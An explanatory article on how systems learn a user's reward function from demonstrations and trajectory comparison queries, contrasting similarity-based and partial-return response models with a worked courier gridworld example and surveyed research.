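# Learning a user's preferences from trajectory demonstrations and comparison queries

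## How choices among courses of action can reveal what a user wants

A system that acts over many steps on someone's behalf, such as a household robot or a self-driving car, needs to know what that person wants, but a designer can rarely write it down in full. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Evaluation*, da Silva, Costa and Lima (2006) give the example of moving fast to a target while using little energy. Anyone can name both aims, but hardly anyone can say how much extra energy they would use to save a second.

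A system can try to learn what a user wants from demonstrations or comparison queries. In a demonstration, the user produces a whole course of action that shows what they want. In a comparison query, the system shows the user two or more courses of action and asks which one they prefer. The user doesn't state the goal outright in either case, so the system has to infer it using an assumption about how people's wants lead to their choices. Two systems with different assumptions can observe the same choice and reach different conclusions about the same person.

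### The decision problem

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each next state given the present state and action, and a reward function r that scores each step. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system receives the rewards and learns to maximize their total. In preference learning, the reward function represents what the user wants, and the system never observes it.

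In the example used throughout, a courier starts at (0,0) on a grid of streets and moves one cell at a time, always reaching the cell it chooses. Each step subtracts 1 from the courier's total reward. Reaching the destination at (0,4) adds 10 and ends the trip. A coin at (2,0) adds 2 the first time the courier reaches it, and a pothole at (1,1) subtracts 6 in addition to the 1 for the step.

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
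|---|---|---|---|
| **y = 4** | destination, +10 | | |
| **y = 3** | | | |
| **y = 2** | | | |
| **y = 1** | | pothole, −6 | |
| **y = 0** | start | | coin, +2 once |

The state consists of the courier's position and whether the coin is still there. Position alone would break the Markov property, because the reward for entering (2,0) depends on whether the courier has already been there.

A policy π is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly at random. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions ξ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), and a short excerpt of a trajectory is a segment. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Many authors multiply a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1, so that early rewards count for more; the courier example leaves this discount out. The optimal value V*(s) is the expected total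 reward from state s onward if one acts as well as possible:

V*(s) = max over π of E[ r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … | start in s, follow π ]

From the start, the straight route north takes four steps and returns 10 − 4 = 6. Fetching the coin first takes eight steps and returns 10 + 2 − 8 = 4. No route returns more than 6, so V*(0,0) = 6.

Learning a separate reward for every state would take a great many observations, so most methods describe a trajectory by a few features φ(ξ) and give each a weight:

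R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

For the courier, the features could count steps, arrivals, coins and potholes, with true weights w = (−1, 10, 2, −6). The straight route has φ = (4, 1, 0, 0) and scores 6; the coin route has φ = (8, 1, 1, 0) and scores 4. Learning what the user wants then means learning these four weights. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng likewise assumed that an expert, such as a driver, tries to maximise a weighted sum of features that the learner already knows.

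Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, mention an agent that collects gold coins in a maze with traps. Its utility is the logarithm of the number of coins if it gets out, and zero otherwise. A fixed reward per coin cannot represent these preferences, but a score for the whole trajectory could. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, defines rewards on whole trajectories partly for this reason. But someone must first choose the right features for that score.

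### From behaviour to a reward function

Demonstrations are the older source of evidence. In 1998 Stuart Russell posed the problem of finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and a model of its environment. Andrew Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The problem is still called inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses the reinforcement learning problem.

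They immediately met a problem they called degeneracy, which is that a large set of reward functions fits any observed policy. A reward that is the same everywhere fits every policy, because it makes no policy better than another. The courier example shows a milder, more common form of the problem. Suppose the user demonstrates the straight route, and the learner knows the step cost and the payment on arrival. The straight route is optimal whether the coin is worth 0, 2 or 3.99, and the detour is better only if the coin is worth more than 4. The learner also cannot tell how much the pothole costs, only that it is not worth a detour.

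Ng and Russell proposed choosing, from all the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from its rivals. That yields a single answer, but the demonstration itself gives no reason to prefer it. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued in 2007 that a typical problem holds too little information for a single answer, and that the learner should keep a probability distribution over reward functions and update it with each observation. Bayes' rule does the updating:

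P(w | answers) ∝ P(w) × P(answer₁ | w) × P(answer₂ | w) × …

The left side is the posterior, the learner's belief about the weights after seeing the evidence. P(w) is the prior, the learner's belief before seeing the evidence. Each remaining factor is the response model, the assumed probability that a user with weights w would give that answer or demonstration. Multiplying the factors assumes that each answer depends only on the question and w, not on what the user said earlier.

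An example shows how much depends on the response model. Suppose the learner is given every weight except the coin's, and its prior puts equal probability on 2 and 8. It shows the user two complete routes to the destination, the straight route and the coin route. The straight route is better if the coin is worth 2 (6 against 4), and the coin route is better if it is worth 8 (10 against 6). The user picks the straight route.

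Now suppose the user picks the better route nine times in ten. The choice of the straight route has probability 0.9 if the coin is worth 2 and 0.1 if it is worth 8, so the posterior probability that the coin is worth 2 rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the user picks the better route only six times in ten, it rises to 0.6. If the user picks the straight route out of habit, whatever the coin is worth, that choice is equally likely under both values and the probability stays at 0.5.

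These differences affect which route the courier takes. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner minimises its average loss by acting optimally for the mean of its posterior reward. Before the question, the coin's mean value is 5 and the coin route is worth 7, so the courier takes the detour. After the answer, a learner that assumes 90 per cent reliability values the coin at 2.6 and goes straight. One that assumes 60 per cent values the coin at 4.4 and the coin route at 6.4, so it still makes the detour. It needs a second answer of the same kind, which lowers the coin's value to about 3.8, before it goes straight.

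The learner's designer has to assume one of these response models, because the user's answer does not reveal which is right. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assumed that the expert tries to maximise total reward, does not explore, and follows a policy that does not change over time. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis restated inverse reinforcement learning as preference elicitation, the older problem in decision theory of finding out which outcomes a person prefers and by how much. They made the link between a person's rewards and policy a separate component of the model, which can take any functional form. The form they used allowed for mistakes, whereas a learner that assumed optimal behaviour would have had to treat mistakes as evidence of what the agent wanted. In their experiments, allowing for mistakes let them recover preferences from an agent whose behaviour fell short of its own aims, and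 then compute a policy that served those aims better than the agent had.

### From showing to comparing

To give a demonstration, a user must know how to do the task and be able to carry it out with the robot's body. Controlling an arm with many joints is difficult even for someone who knows exactly what it should do. Bıyık also points to research on autonomous driving suggesting that people want a car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. If so, a learner trained on even a flawless recording of their driving would infer the wrong preferences.

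Sometimes nobody can demonstrate at all. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag came to the problem from swarm robotics, where the aim concerns the whole swarm and no one knows what an individual robot should do to bring it about. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) they had the robot do the demonstrating. It performs a policy, the expert ranks the performance against earlier ones, the learner fits a linear score to the rankings, and the robot uses that score to find the next policy to try. The expert needs only to recognise the better of two behaviours. (In the same year and at the same conference, *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011) also joined preference learning to reinforcement learning, with rankings of single actions instead of whole behaviours.)

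Da Silva and colleagues had earlier used a similar idea, replacing the demonstrator with an evaluator that judges which of two behaviours is better. Their simulation of rescue robots also shows that comparisons reveal only the preferences on which the available options differ. The evaluator was a program with fixed weights for walking distance, doors and stairs. A robot that could neither open doors nor climb stairs finished learning after three comparisons, because the weights for doors and stairs made no difference to anything it could do. When the researchers gave the weights it had learned to a robot that could open doors, that robot scored −0.870 on one of the objectives, where −0.768 was possible. The more capable robots needed 10 to 28 comparisons, and the weights they learned transferred almost without loss.

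A comparison also provides less information than a demonstration, which supplies an action for every state along the way. A choice between two trajectories yields at most one bit, so researchers soon became concerned about the number of questions. In *APRIL* (2012), a sequel by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, the learner chose which behaviour to show next, and a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two standard test problems.

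Queries also differ in how much behaviour they show. Akrour and his colleagues showed whole trajectories. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli asked about pairs of short segments that begin in the same state, because a person can take in two short clips and judge them. The segments were ten steps long in most of their tests, and a few seconds of riding for a simulated bicycle. They used the same Bayesian rule as above but placed the prior on the user's policy instead of on the reward weights. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag later pointed out in *Interactive Robot Education* that short segments work only if the learner can start them in states that matter, while whole trajectories invite more errors of judgement because they are long.

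### Three segments to choose between

A user's choice is harder to interpret when the options are segments of trajectories rather than whole ones. When both options run to the destination, the user can see everything they might care about. A segment stops partway, and the user may judge it by what it shows, where it leaves the courier, or how it compares with what they had in mind. Researchers have built response models on each of these. Wilson and colleagues assume the user picks the segment closest to what they would have done themselves. Most later work assumes the user picks the one that collects more reward, while *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that the user picks the one with the better decisions.

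Here are three things the courier could do in its first two steps. The last column gives the optimal value of each segment's final state, which is the most the courier can still collect from there.

| Segment | Cells entered | What happens | Optimal value of the end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0,1), (0,2) | two steps straight north | 8 |
| B | (1,0), (2,0) | two steps east, to the coin | 4 |
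| C | (0,1), (1,1) | one step north, one east, into the pothole | 6 |

After A, the destination is two steps away, so the remaining value is 10 − 2 = 8. After B, it is six steps away, so the remaining value is 10 − 6 = 4. The coin doesn't count because the courier has already collected it. After C, the destination is four steps away, so the remaining value is 10 − 4 = 6. The pothole doesn't count because the courier has already gone through it. By this measure, C ends in a better place than B.

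Suppose the courier is carrying your parcel, and you want exactly what the rewards on the map describe. Which of the three segments do you like most, and which least?

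## Choosing the trajectory closest to what one would do oneself

According to the rewards on the map, A is the best start and C, which ends in the pothole, is the worst. A simple way for the user to choose is the similarity-based response, which means picking the trajectory closest to what they would have done from the same starting state. Here the user would have gone straight north, so they pick A. But a user who follows this rule strictly also prefers C to B, because C at least begins by going north.

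This idea generalizes to the ideal point model, which Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) credit to Coombs in 1950 in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*. In this model, the items and the user's ideal are points in the same space, and the user prefers whichever of two items is nearer to the ideal. For trajectories, the ideal changes with the starting state, so a single fixed point per user is not enough. Wilson and colleagues instead derive the ideal from a policy.

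### From a distance to an answer

They suppose that the user has a target policy in mind, even if the user couldn't carry it out. In their experiments, a policy scores each action with a weighted sum of state features and picks an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. θ is the list of weights, and θ* is the list for the user's target policy. The list has 12 weights for balancing a pole on a cart and 100 for riding a bicycle.

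The distance between two trajectories of the same length is the sum of their differences in state and action, step by step:

f(ξ, ξ′) = Σₜ ( ‖sₜ − s′ₜ‖ + ‖aₜ − a′ₜ‖ )

The user's own trajectory may not be certain, because the target policy can act at random and so can the world. Wilson and colleagues therefore use the expected distance to the trajectories that the target policy would produce:

d(ξ, θ*) = E[ f(ξ, ξ*) ], where θ* generates ξ* from the first state of ξ

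They also let the user make mistakes. The user compares the two expected distances with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ, which gives the probability of each answer:

P(user picks ξᵢ over ξⱼ) = Φ( (d(ξⱼ, θ*) − d(ξᵢ, θ*)) / σ )

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It is 0.5 at zero, so a user picks at random between two equally distant segments, and it approaches 1 as ξⱼ's distance exceeds ξᵢ's by more.

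For the courier, the Manhattan distance (the number of blocks between two cells) is enough to compare positions. Only one route is best, so the user's own first two steps are certain to be (0,1) and then (0,2).

| Segment | Distance after step 1 | Distance after step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If σ is 4, the user picks A over C 69 per cent of the time and A over B 93 per cent. They pick C over B 84 per cent of the time, even though C includes the pothole. Counting the actions as well, as Wilson and colleagues do, doesn't change the order.

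The learner uses this model to infer θ* from the answers. It applies Bayes' rule with a normal prior centred on zero, which favours small weights. The resulting posterior has no simple formula, so Wilson and colleagues draw samples from it with Hybrid Monte Carlo. This method treats θ as the position of a puck on a surface that is low where the posterior is high. It gives the puck a random push, follows its slide for a while, and accepts or rejects its final position by a rule that makes the samples follow the posterior in the long run.

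The sampling method needs the gradient of the log posterior, which depends on how d(ξ, θ) changes with θ. The learner estimates this change by simulating a batch of trajectories from θ, multiplying each trajectory's distance from ξ by the gradient of its log-probability with respect to θ, and averaging the results. The transition probabilities drop out of that gradient because they don't depend on θ, though the learner still needs a simulator to generate the trajectories. From a large set of sampled policies, the learner then acts on the one with the highest posterior probability.

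The samples are policies, so they can be used directly or shown to the user. But as Akrour and colleagues pointed out, updating the posterior after each new answer takes a lot of computation, because measuring how similar a policy is to the segments in the question requires many simulated runs of that policy.

### Why not add up the reward?

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017), in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, borrowed the rule for a learner that is uncertain about the user's reward function. When their robot offers a choice between short trajectories, they assume that the user picks the one most similar to what the user would do. When it offers whole policies, they instead assume that the user picks the one with the highest expected total reward.

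They made the switch because a short segment can end before the reward the user is heading for. In the courier's first two steps, A collects −2 because it loses a point per step and hasn't reached a reward yet. B also loses 2 points for its steps but picks up the coin, so it collects 0. A user who added up the reward inside each segment would choose B over A, even though they want the courier to go north. The 10 points that make north worthwhile are two steps past the end of A. Judging by similarity avoids this mistake because the user already considers the destination when planning what they would do themselves.

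This is a good argument against adding up the reward in a short segment, but a weaker argument for similarity. One could also account for the distant reward by adding what the courier can still collect onward from the segment's last cell. That gives 6 for A, 4 for B and −2 for C, which puts A first without preferring the pothole to the coin.

Whether users follow this rule also depends on how the question is worded. Zhang and colleagues paraphrase it as "which of these short plans most resembles what you would want to do?" Wilson and colleagues describe an expert who indicates which trajectory is most similar to the target behaviour. A user who answers that question literally will follow the rule almost by definition. If the system instead asks "which do you prefer?", the rule is a guess about the user's psychology and could easily be wrong.

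### Where closeness misleads

The learner predicts that the user prefers C to B because the pothole's cost affects the answer only through the route the user would take, which already avoids the pothole. This is a general weakness of judging trajectories by their closeness to the user's own route. If the pothole's cost were 600 instead of 6, the user would still go straight north, C and B would still score 2 and 6, and the learner would still predict that the user prefers C.

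Two trajectories can be close together and still have very different outcomes. The bicycle simulated by Wilson and colleagues falls when it leans more than 12 degrees. Leans of 11 and 13 degrees differ by only about 0.035 radians, which adds very little to the distance, but the bicycle is upright at 11 degrees and has fallen at 13. Timing causes the opposite error. If a car follows exactly the line the user would have driven at 15 metres per second, but one second late, it is 15 metres from where the user would have been at every moment. A car level with the user's position but in the oncoming lane is only about 3.5 metres away. If the user prefers the trajectory whose positions are closest to their own, they should prefer the car in the oncoming lane.

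The rule also has trouble when several routes are equally good. Suppose the courier's destination is moved to (2,2) and the coin is removed. Six routes reach the destination in four steps, and four of them go through the pothole at (1,1). The two good routes go north twice and then east twice, or east twice and then north twice. Suppose the user would pick each of these half the time. Segment A matches the start of one good route exactly and is 6 away from the other, so its expected distance is 3. The same is true of segment B. Segment C, which enters the pothole, is 2 away from one good route and 4 away from the other, so its expected distance is also 3. The model therefore predicts that the user has no preference among the three segments.

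The problem gets worse if the user slightly favours one route. If they go north first 60 per cent of the time, A scores 2.4, C 2.8 and B 3.6, so by this measure the user should prefer C, which has the pothole, to B, which is a good route. Averaging causes this, because a segment that runs between two good routes can be fairly close to both without being good itself. Measuring the distance to the nearest route the user might take would give A and B a score of 0 and C a score of 2. Neither paper does this, and it would create a different problem, because a route the user takes once in a thousand trips would count as much as their usual one.

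Other users have no idea what they would do. Wilson and colleagues reply that an expert can often recognise behaviour close to what they want even when they cannot demonstrate it. That is plausible when the user can picture the movement. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by comparing short clips. Most people can picture a backflip, but hardly anyone knows which force each joint should apply. They could therefore judge how close the robot's positions are to what they picture, but not how close its actions are, and the distance that Wilson and colleagues use includes both. In the swarm robotics problem described earlier, the user has no picture to compare the robots' behaviour with.

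### Who decides what counts as close

In both papers the designer supplies the distance measure. Wilson and colleagues say that more sophisticated measures would fit into their model just as easily. The choice matters a good deal. In their bicycle task, an action combines a torque of −1, 0 or 1 on the handlebars with a shift of the rider by −0.02, 0 or 0.02. If the distance uses these numbers unscaled, one step of torque counts fifty times as much as one step of the rider's shift, and nobody asked the user whether they would weight the two that way.

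A better distance could fix the courier example. Suppose the state also records how many potholes the courier has hit, and the designer counts each one as 5 blocks. C now scores 7 and B scores 6, which is the right order because the user prefers the coin to the pothole. But any value below 4 blocks would have left the order wrong. To choose the value, the designer needs to know roughly how much the user minds potholes, which is part of what the learner was supposed to find out.

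The alternative is to learn the distance from people. Xu (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, estimated one user's ideal point together with an unknown distance. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, extended this to many users who share a distance but have different ideals. They tested it on data from 48 people who had compared pairs drawn from 37 colours. The colours' coordinates were designed so that pairs the same distance apart look equally different to the human eye. Learning only each person's ideal colour and using this ready-made distance predicted preferences markedly worse than learning the distance too. The learned distance depended mostly on lightness. A careful measure of how alike things look can therefore be a poor measure of how people compare them when stating preferences.

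Learning a distance takes many answers because it has many unknowns. With d coordinates, the ideal point has d unknown numbers, and a distance of the kind these papers use has d(d+1)/2. A two-step segment on the courier's map has 4 coordinates, so the ideal has 4 unknowns and the distance has 10. For a ten-step segment, which has 20 coordinates, the counts are 20 and 210. Canal and colleagues showed that when many users share one distance, each user needs to give only about as many answers as it takes to find their own ideal. But Wang and colleagues proved that if each user answers d or fewer questions about items in general position, the answers give no information about the distance, even with infinitely many users. They found a way around this limit for items that fall into groups with simpler structure. All of these results assume one fixed ideal per user, whereas a user of the courier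 has a different ideal for every starting cell.

Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, asked people about similarity directly. SIRL stands for similarity-based implicit representation learning. The system shows a person three trajectories of a robot arm and asks which two are most alike. Two paths that look quite different may count as alike because both carry the mug low over the table and well clear of the laptop. From the answers, a neural network learns to turn each trajectory into a short list of numbers φ(ξ), with distance measured by

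d(ξ₁, ξ₂) = ‖φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₂)‖²

Training penalises the network unless the two trajectories that the person paired are closer to each other than either is to the third, by at least a set margin. On the courier's map, Manhattan distance pairs A with C, which are 2 apart. Someone who thinks first about damage would pair A with B, and a network trained on their answers would learn to treat the pothole as a big difference.

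SIRL uses similarity to find out which features people notice, then learns a reward on those features from ordinary comparisons. It assumes that users answer these comparisons by tending to pick the trajectory with more reward, not by judging similarity. The distance it learns could still replace the designer's distance in the similarity-based response.

In simulation, with a robot arm whose trajectories consist of 2,037 numbers, SIRL had no clear advantage after 100 similarity questions but beat every alternative after 1,000. Bobu and colleagues then had ten people answer 100 similarity questions each. The features learned from their pooled answers predicted the true ones, height above the table and distance from the laptop, about twice as well as those of an untrained network. Rewards built on the learned features also predicted new preferences better, even for a person whose similarity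 answers the researchers had left out. The improvement was much smaller than in simulation, however. Most participants had a technical background, and the researchers had told them beforehand which two features mattered. Some still found it hard to weigh one feature against the other, and some misjudged the paths because the screen showed a three-dimensional scene from one angle.

### A policy or a reward

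Wilson and colleagues learn the user's policy, while Zhang and colleagues learn the user's reward function. Zhang's robot begins with a list of candidate reward functions and a probability for each. For each candidate, it computes the optimal policy, which is what a user with that reward would do, and uses that policy to predict which segment the user would pick. After each answer, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

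The earlier question was whether the coin is worth 2 or 8. If it is worth 8, the user would fetch it first, so B is at distance 0 and C at distance 4. If it is worth 2, B is at distance 6 and C at distance 2. The robot shows B and C, and the user picks C. Zhang and colleagues assume the user never makes a mistake, so in their model the coin must be worth 2. Wilson and colleagues allow for errors, and in their model, with σ still at 4, the probability that the coin is worth 2 rises from 0.5 to 0.84. The learner reaches the right conclusion about the coin even though the user picked the trajectory with the pothole.

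The two approaches behave differently when the task changes. If the destination moves to (2,4), a courier that knows the rewards can plan again. It finds that the coin now lies on one of the shortest routes and goes east to collect it. A courier that has only learned to go north from the start has no reason to change direction, because its policy doesn't record why going north was good. A learned policy can still handle new starting states in the same task, since it depends on features of the state. It also doesn't need a list of candidate rewards that includes the true one, or an optimal plan for each candidate.

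A learned policy also copies the user's mistakes. A user who chooses the segment closest to what they would do cannot indicate that the robot has found something better, because no segment can be closer to the target policy than what that policy would do. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the user would act optimally.

### Evidence from people

Neither paper tested the rule on people. Wilson and colleagues simulated the user with a program that knew a hand-designed target policy and answered according to their own model. Zhang and colleagues also simulated the user, gave the robot the correct response model, and left the effects of a wrong one to later work. Both sets of experiments show that a learner can recover such a user's preferences. Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether Wilson and colleagues' method would work with real human feedback.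 No published experiment appears to have given people comparison queries and checked whether similarity predicts their answers. Research on how people compare segments has focused on other models. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), for example, selected segments that would distinguish users who add up the reward from users who judge the decisions.

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang et al., 2018) provides the closest evidence, from a study of 15 students who drove in a simulator. They later rode as passengers in four automated styles, without being told that one was a smoothed recording of their own driving. Nine of the 15 preferred a different style to their own on at least one task, and on the whole they preferred more defensive driving. Yet on each task, between 80 and 93 per cent gave their highest rating to the style they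 thought was closest to their own. Between 46 and 67 per cent were wrong about which style was closest.

This suggests reading "what one would do oneself" as what the user imagines doing. Wilson and colleagues' learner could target that imagined driving without any recording of the user's actual driving, because it uses only the user's answers. However, the students rated how much they liked a style and how similar it was to their own in the same interview, so some may have judged a ride similar to their own driving because they had enjoyed it.

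Later studies give the rule less support. *MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that imitates a person's driving and can make it more cautious or more aggressive. Of 24 participants, more than a quarter preferred the cautious version to the imitation, and more than a fifth preferred the aggressive one. People trusted a car more when they thought it drove like them, but the correlation was only 0.16. In another simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), only some drivers preferred a style like their own, and most preferred a passive style that adjusted to oncoming traffic. All three studies asked about whole rides, so they are only indirect evidence of how people choose between two short segments from the same starting point.

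*Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a study in which five volunteers compared segments of simulated behaviour, with each segment's total reward displayed on the screen. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the segment with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. They may have been comparing the segments with their own idea of how the movement should go, or judging whether the robot was making good decisions. The study did not test which.

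## Choosing the trajectory with the higher total reward

Those volunteers could see each segment's total reward and still sometimes chose the segment with the lower total. Yet most systems that learn from comparison queries assume that the user adds up the reward inside each segment and tends to pick the one with the larger sum. This sum, called the segment's partial return, excludes any reward after the segment ends.

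On the courier's map, partial return ranks B above A, 0 to −2, even though A begins the best route. But it does rank C, which hits the pothole, last at −8, which the similarity-based response failed to do.

The usual version of the model allows for mistakes and makes them rarer as the gap between the two sums grows:

P(user picks σ₁ over σ₂) = logistic( β × (sum of rewards in σ₁ − sum of rewards in σ₂) )

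The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. It is 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones. With the rationality parameter β set to 1, the user picks A over B with probability logistic(−2), which is about 0.12, and A over C with probability about 0.998.

### Where the formula comes from

The formula is a special case of a choice rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Each option has a positive strength v, and the probability of choosing it is its share of the total:

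P(i) = vᵢ / (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

Boltzmann choice fills in the strengths by setting v = exp(β × score). The exponential is positive even when the score is negative, as A's is, and it makes the probabilities depend only on differences between scores. For two segments with partial returns R₁ and R₂, this gives

P(1) = exp(βR₁) / (exp(βR₁) + exp(βR₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R₁ − R₂)))

which is the logistic formula again. Statisticians call the two-option form the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Economists call it a logit model, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats learning from comparisons as estimating a logit model in which the alternatives are segments. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

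Each extra point of reward multiplies the odds of picking a trajectory by e^β. With β = 1, B's two-point lead over A makes the odds about 7.4 to 1 that the user picks B. The user picks A 45 per cent of the time with β = 0.1, and about once in 22,000 questions with β = 5. With β = 0, the user is equally likely to pick either trajectory.

Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so answers alone cannot determine both β and the scale of the rewards. For this reason, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* mostly sets β to 1, and any difference in β shows up as larger or smaller learned rewards. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) instead limits the length of the weight vector to 1. The courier's known step cost of 1 already fixes the scale, so β is no longer arbitrary there, and a wrong value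 would distort the other rewards.

### Fitting rewards to answers

To learn a reward function r̂, most systems minimise the cross-entropy loss over all the questions asked:

loss(r̂) = −Σ [ μ₁ log P(σ₁ over σ₂ | r̂) + μ₂ log P(σ₂ over σ₁ | r̂) ]

If the user picks σ₁, then μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the user calls the segments equally good, both are 0.5. Minimising this loss finds the rewards that make the observed answers most probable. This method uses the same likelihoods as Bayes' rule, but it has no prior and returns a single reward function instead of a distribution.

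Suppose the learner knows everything except the coin's value, and the user picks A over B once. If the coin is worth 2, that answer has probability 0.12 and a loss of 2.13. If the coin is worth 0, the two segments tie and the loss falls to 0.69, so fitting this one answer lowers the coin's estimated value. After many answers, of which 12 per cent favour A, the loss is lowest at the coin's true value of 2.

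One can also use the formula in reverse to calculate the difference in total reward from evaluators' preferences. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) ask several evaluators the same question, take the share p who prefer the first segment, and compute log(p/(1 − p)). For p = 0.12 this is −2.0, the difference between A and B. Their algorithm uses these differences to improve the policy without fitting a reward function.

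Whether the calculation is correct depends on why the users chose as they did. If 90 per cent of them pick A because they want the courier to go north, the calculation still puts A's reward 2.2 points ahead. The two segments take the same number of steps and differ in reward only by the coin. A learner that assumes users choose by partial return would therefore conclude that these users want the courier to avoid coins.

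Cross-entropy is also sensitive to slips. If someone clicks on C when they meant B, the loss under the true rewards is 8, as much as the total for 63 ordinary answers preferring B to A. Christiano and colleagues assume that the user answers at random 10 per cent of the time, because people sometimes err even when the difference is extreme. This reduces the loss for the slip to 3. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) replaces cross-entropy with a loss that is based on the hyperbolic tangent of the difference in returns and cannot exceed 2 for any answer. In three simulated control tasks, rewards trained with this loss matched or beat those trained with cross-entropy.

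### Other ways of making mistakes

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, use a simpler model of error. Their user picks the better path with a fixed probability p above one half, however close the two paths are in total reward. The user in the opening example who picked the better route nine times in ten fits this model. If p is 1, the user never errs. Boltzmann choice approaches this noiseless limit as β grows.

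The table gives the probability of picking the segment with the higher partial return under each model. In the first row, the coin is worth only 0.1, so B's partial return is 0.1 higher than A's.

| Comparison | Gap | Boltzmann, β = 1 | Boltzmann with 10% random answers | Fixed error, p = 0.9 | Noiseless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A, coin worth 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1 |
| B over A | 2 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 1 |
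| A over C | 6 | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1 |

A fixed error rate is hard to believe in the first row, where almost no one could tell the segments apart, but more plausible in the last, where the remaining errors are slips of attention. Wilde and colleagues knew it was a simplification, and they simulated users whose error rate depended on how similar the paths were. Their learner still performed well, even though it assumed a fixed error rate.

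With noiseless choice, each answer rules out some possible weights. If the user prefers σ₁ to σ₂, the true weights must satisfy w · (φ(σ₁) − φ(σ₂)) > 0, and the learner keeps only weights that satisfy every such inequality. This is fast and simple, but one mistaken answer can permanently eliminate the true weights. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) use a linear program to solve the inequalities when a language model answers the questions. They argue that the Boltzmann error model, devised to describe people, may not suit a language model's answers.

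### How partial return became the default

Two papers from 2017 set the pattern for later work. In one, *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues had people compare trajectories of a simulated car among other moving cars. In Bıyık and Sadigh's later restatement, the two trajectories start from the same state, each trajectory's reward is a weighted sum of its features, w · φ(ξ), and the user's answer follows the logistic formula.

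Christiano and colleagues replaced the hand-designed features with a neural network that scores each step, and applied the model to much larger problems. Contractors compared pairs of clips, each lasting one or two seconds, and answered most questions in three to five seconds. With 700 simulated answers per task, the learner nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight robotics tasks, and training on human answers usually worked only slightly less well. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human answers per game.

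Their clips generally began in different states, which makes partial return harder to defend. If the straight route to the courier's destination is cut in half, the first half is segment A, with a return of −2, and the second half has a return of 10 − 2 = 8. Both halves belong to the same perfect trip, yet with β = 1 the model predicts that the user will prefer the second half more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

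In Enduro, a racing game, the raters also seemed to judge by something other than total reward. They tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, and the resulting agent did better than one trained on the game's own score. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to the raters in effect reshaping the reward. It is at least as natural to suppose that the raters could see where the car was heading and judged by that.

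Partial return is still the default in 2026. According to Muslimani and colleagues, most methods for learning from preferences closely follow Christiano and colleagues and change only how many answers they need or how they train the policy. For example, *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) fits the standard model to 350 comparisons of an off-road robot's paths, alongside the reasons people gave for their choices.

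*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) objects to scoring a segment by the sum of its rewards, because people judge an unfinished segment by imagining how it will continue. Assmus and colleagues agree, and add to the sum the expected future reward under the policy that the user is watching. If the courier acts optimally from then on, the scores are those worked out earlier, 6 for A and 4 for B. With β = 1, the probability of picking A over B rises from 0.12 to 0.88.

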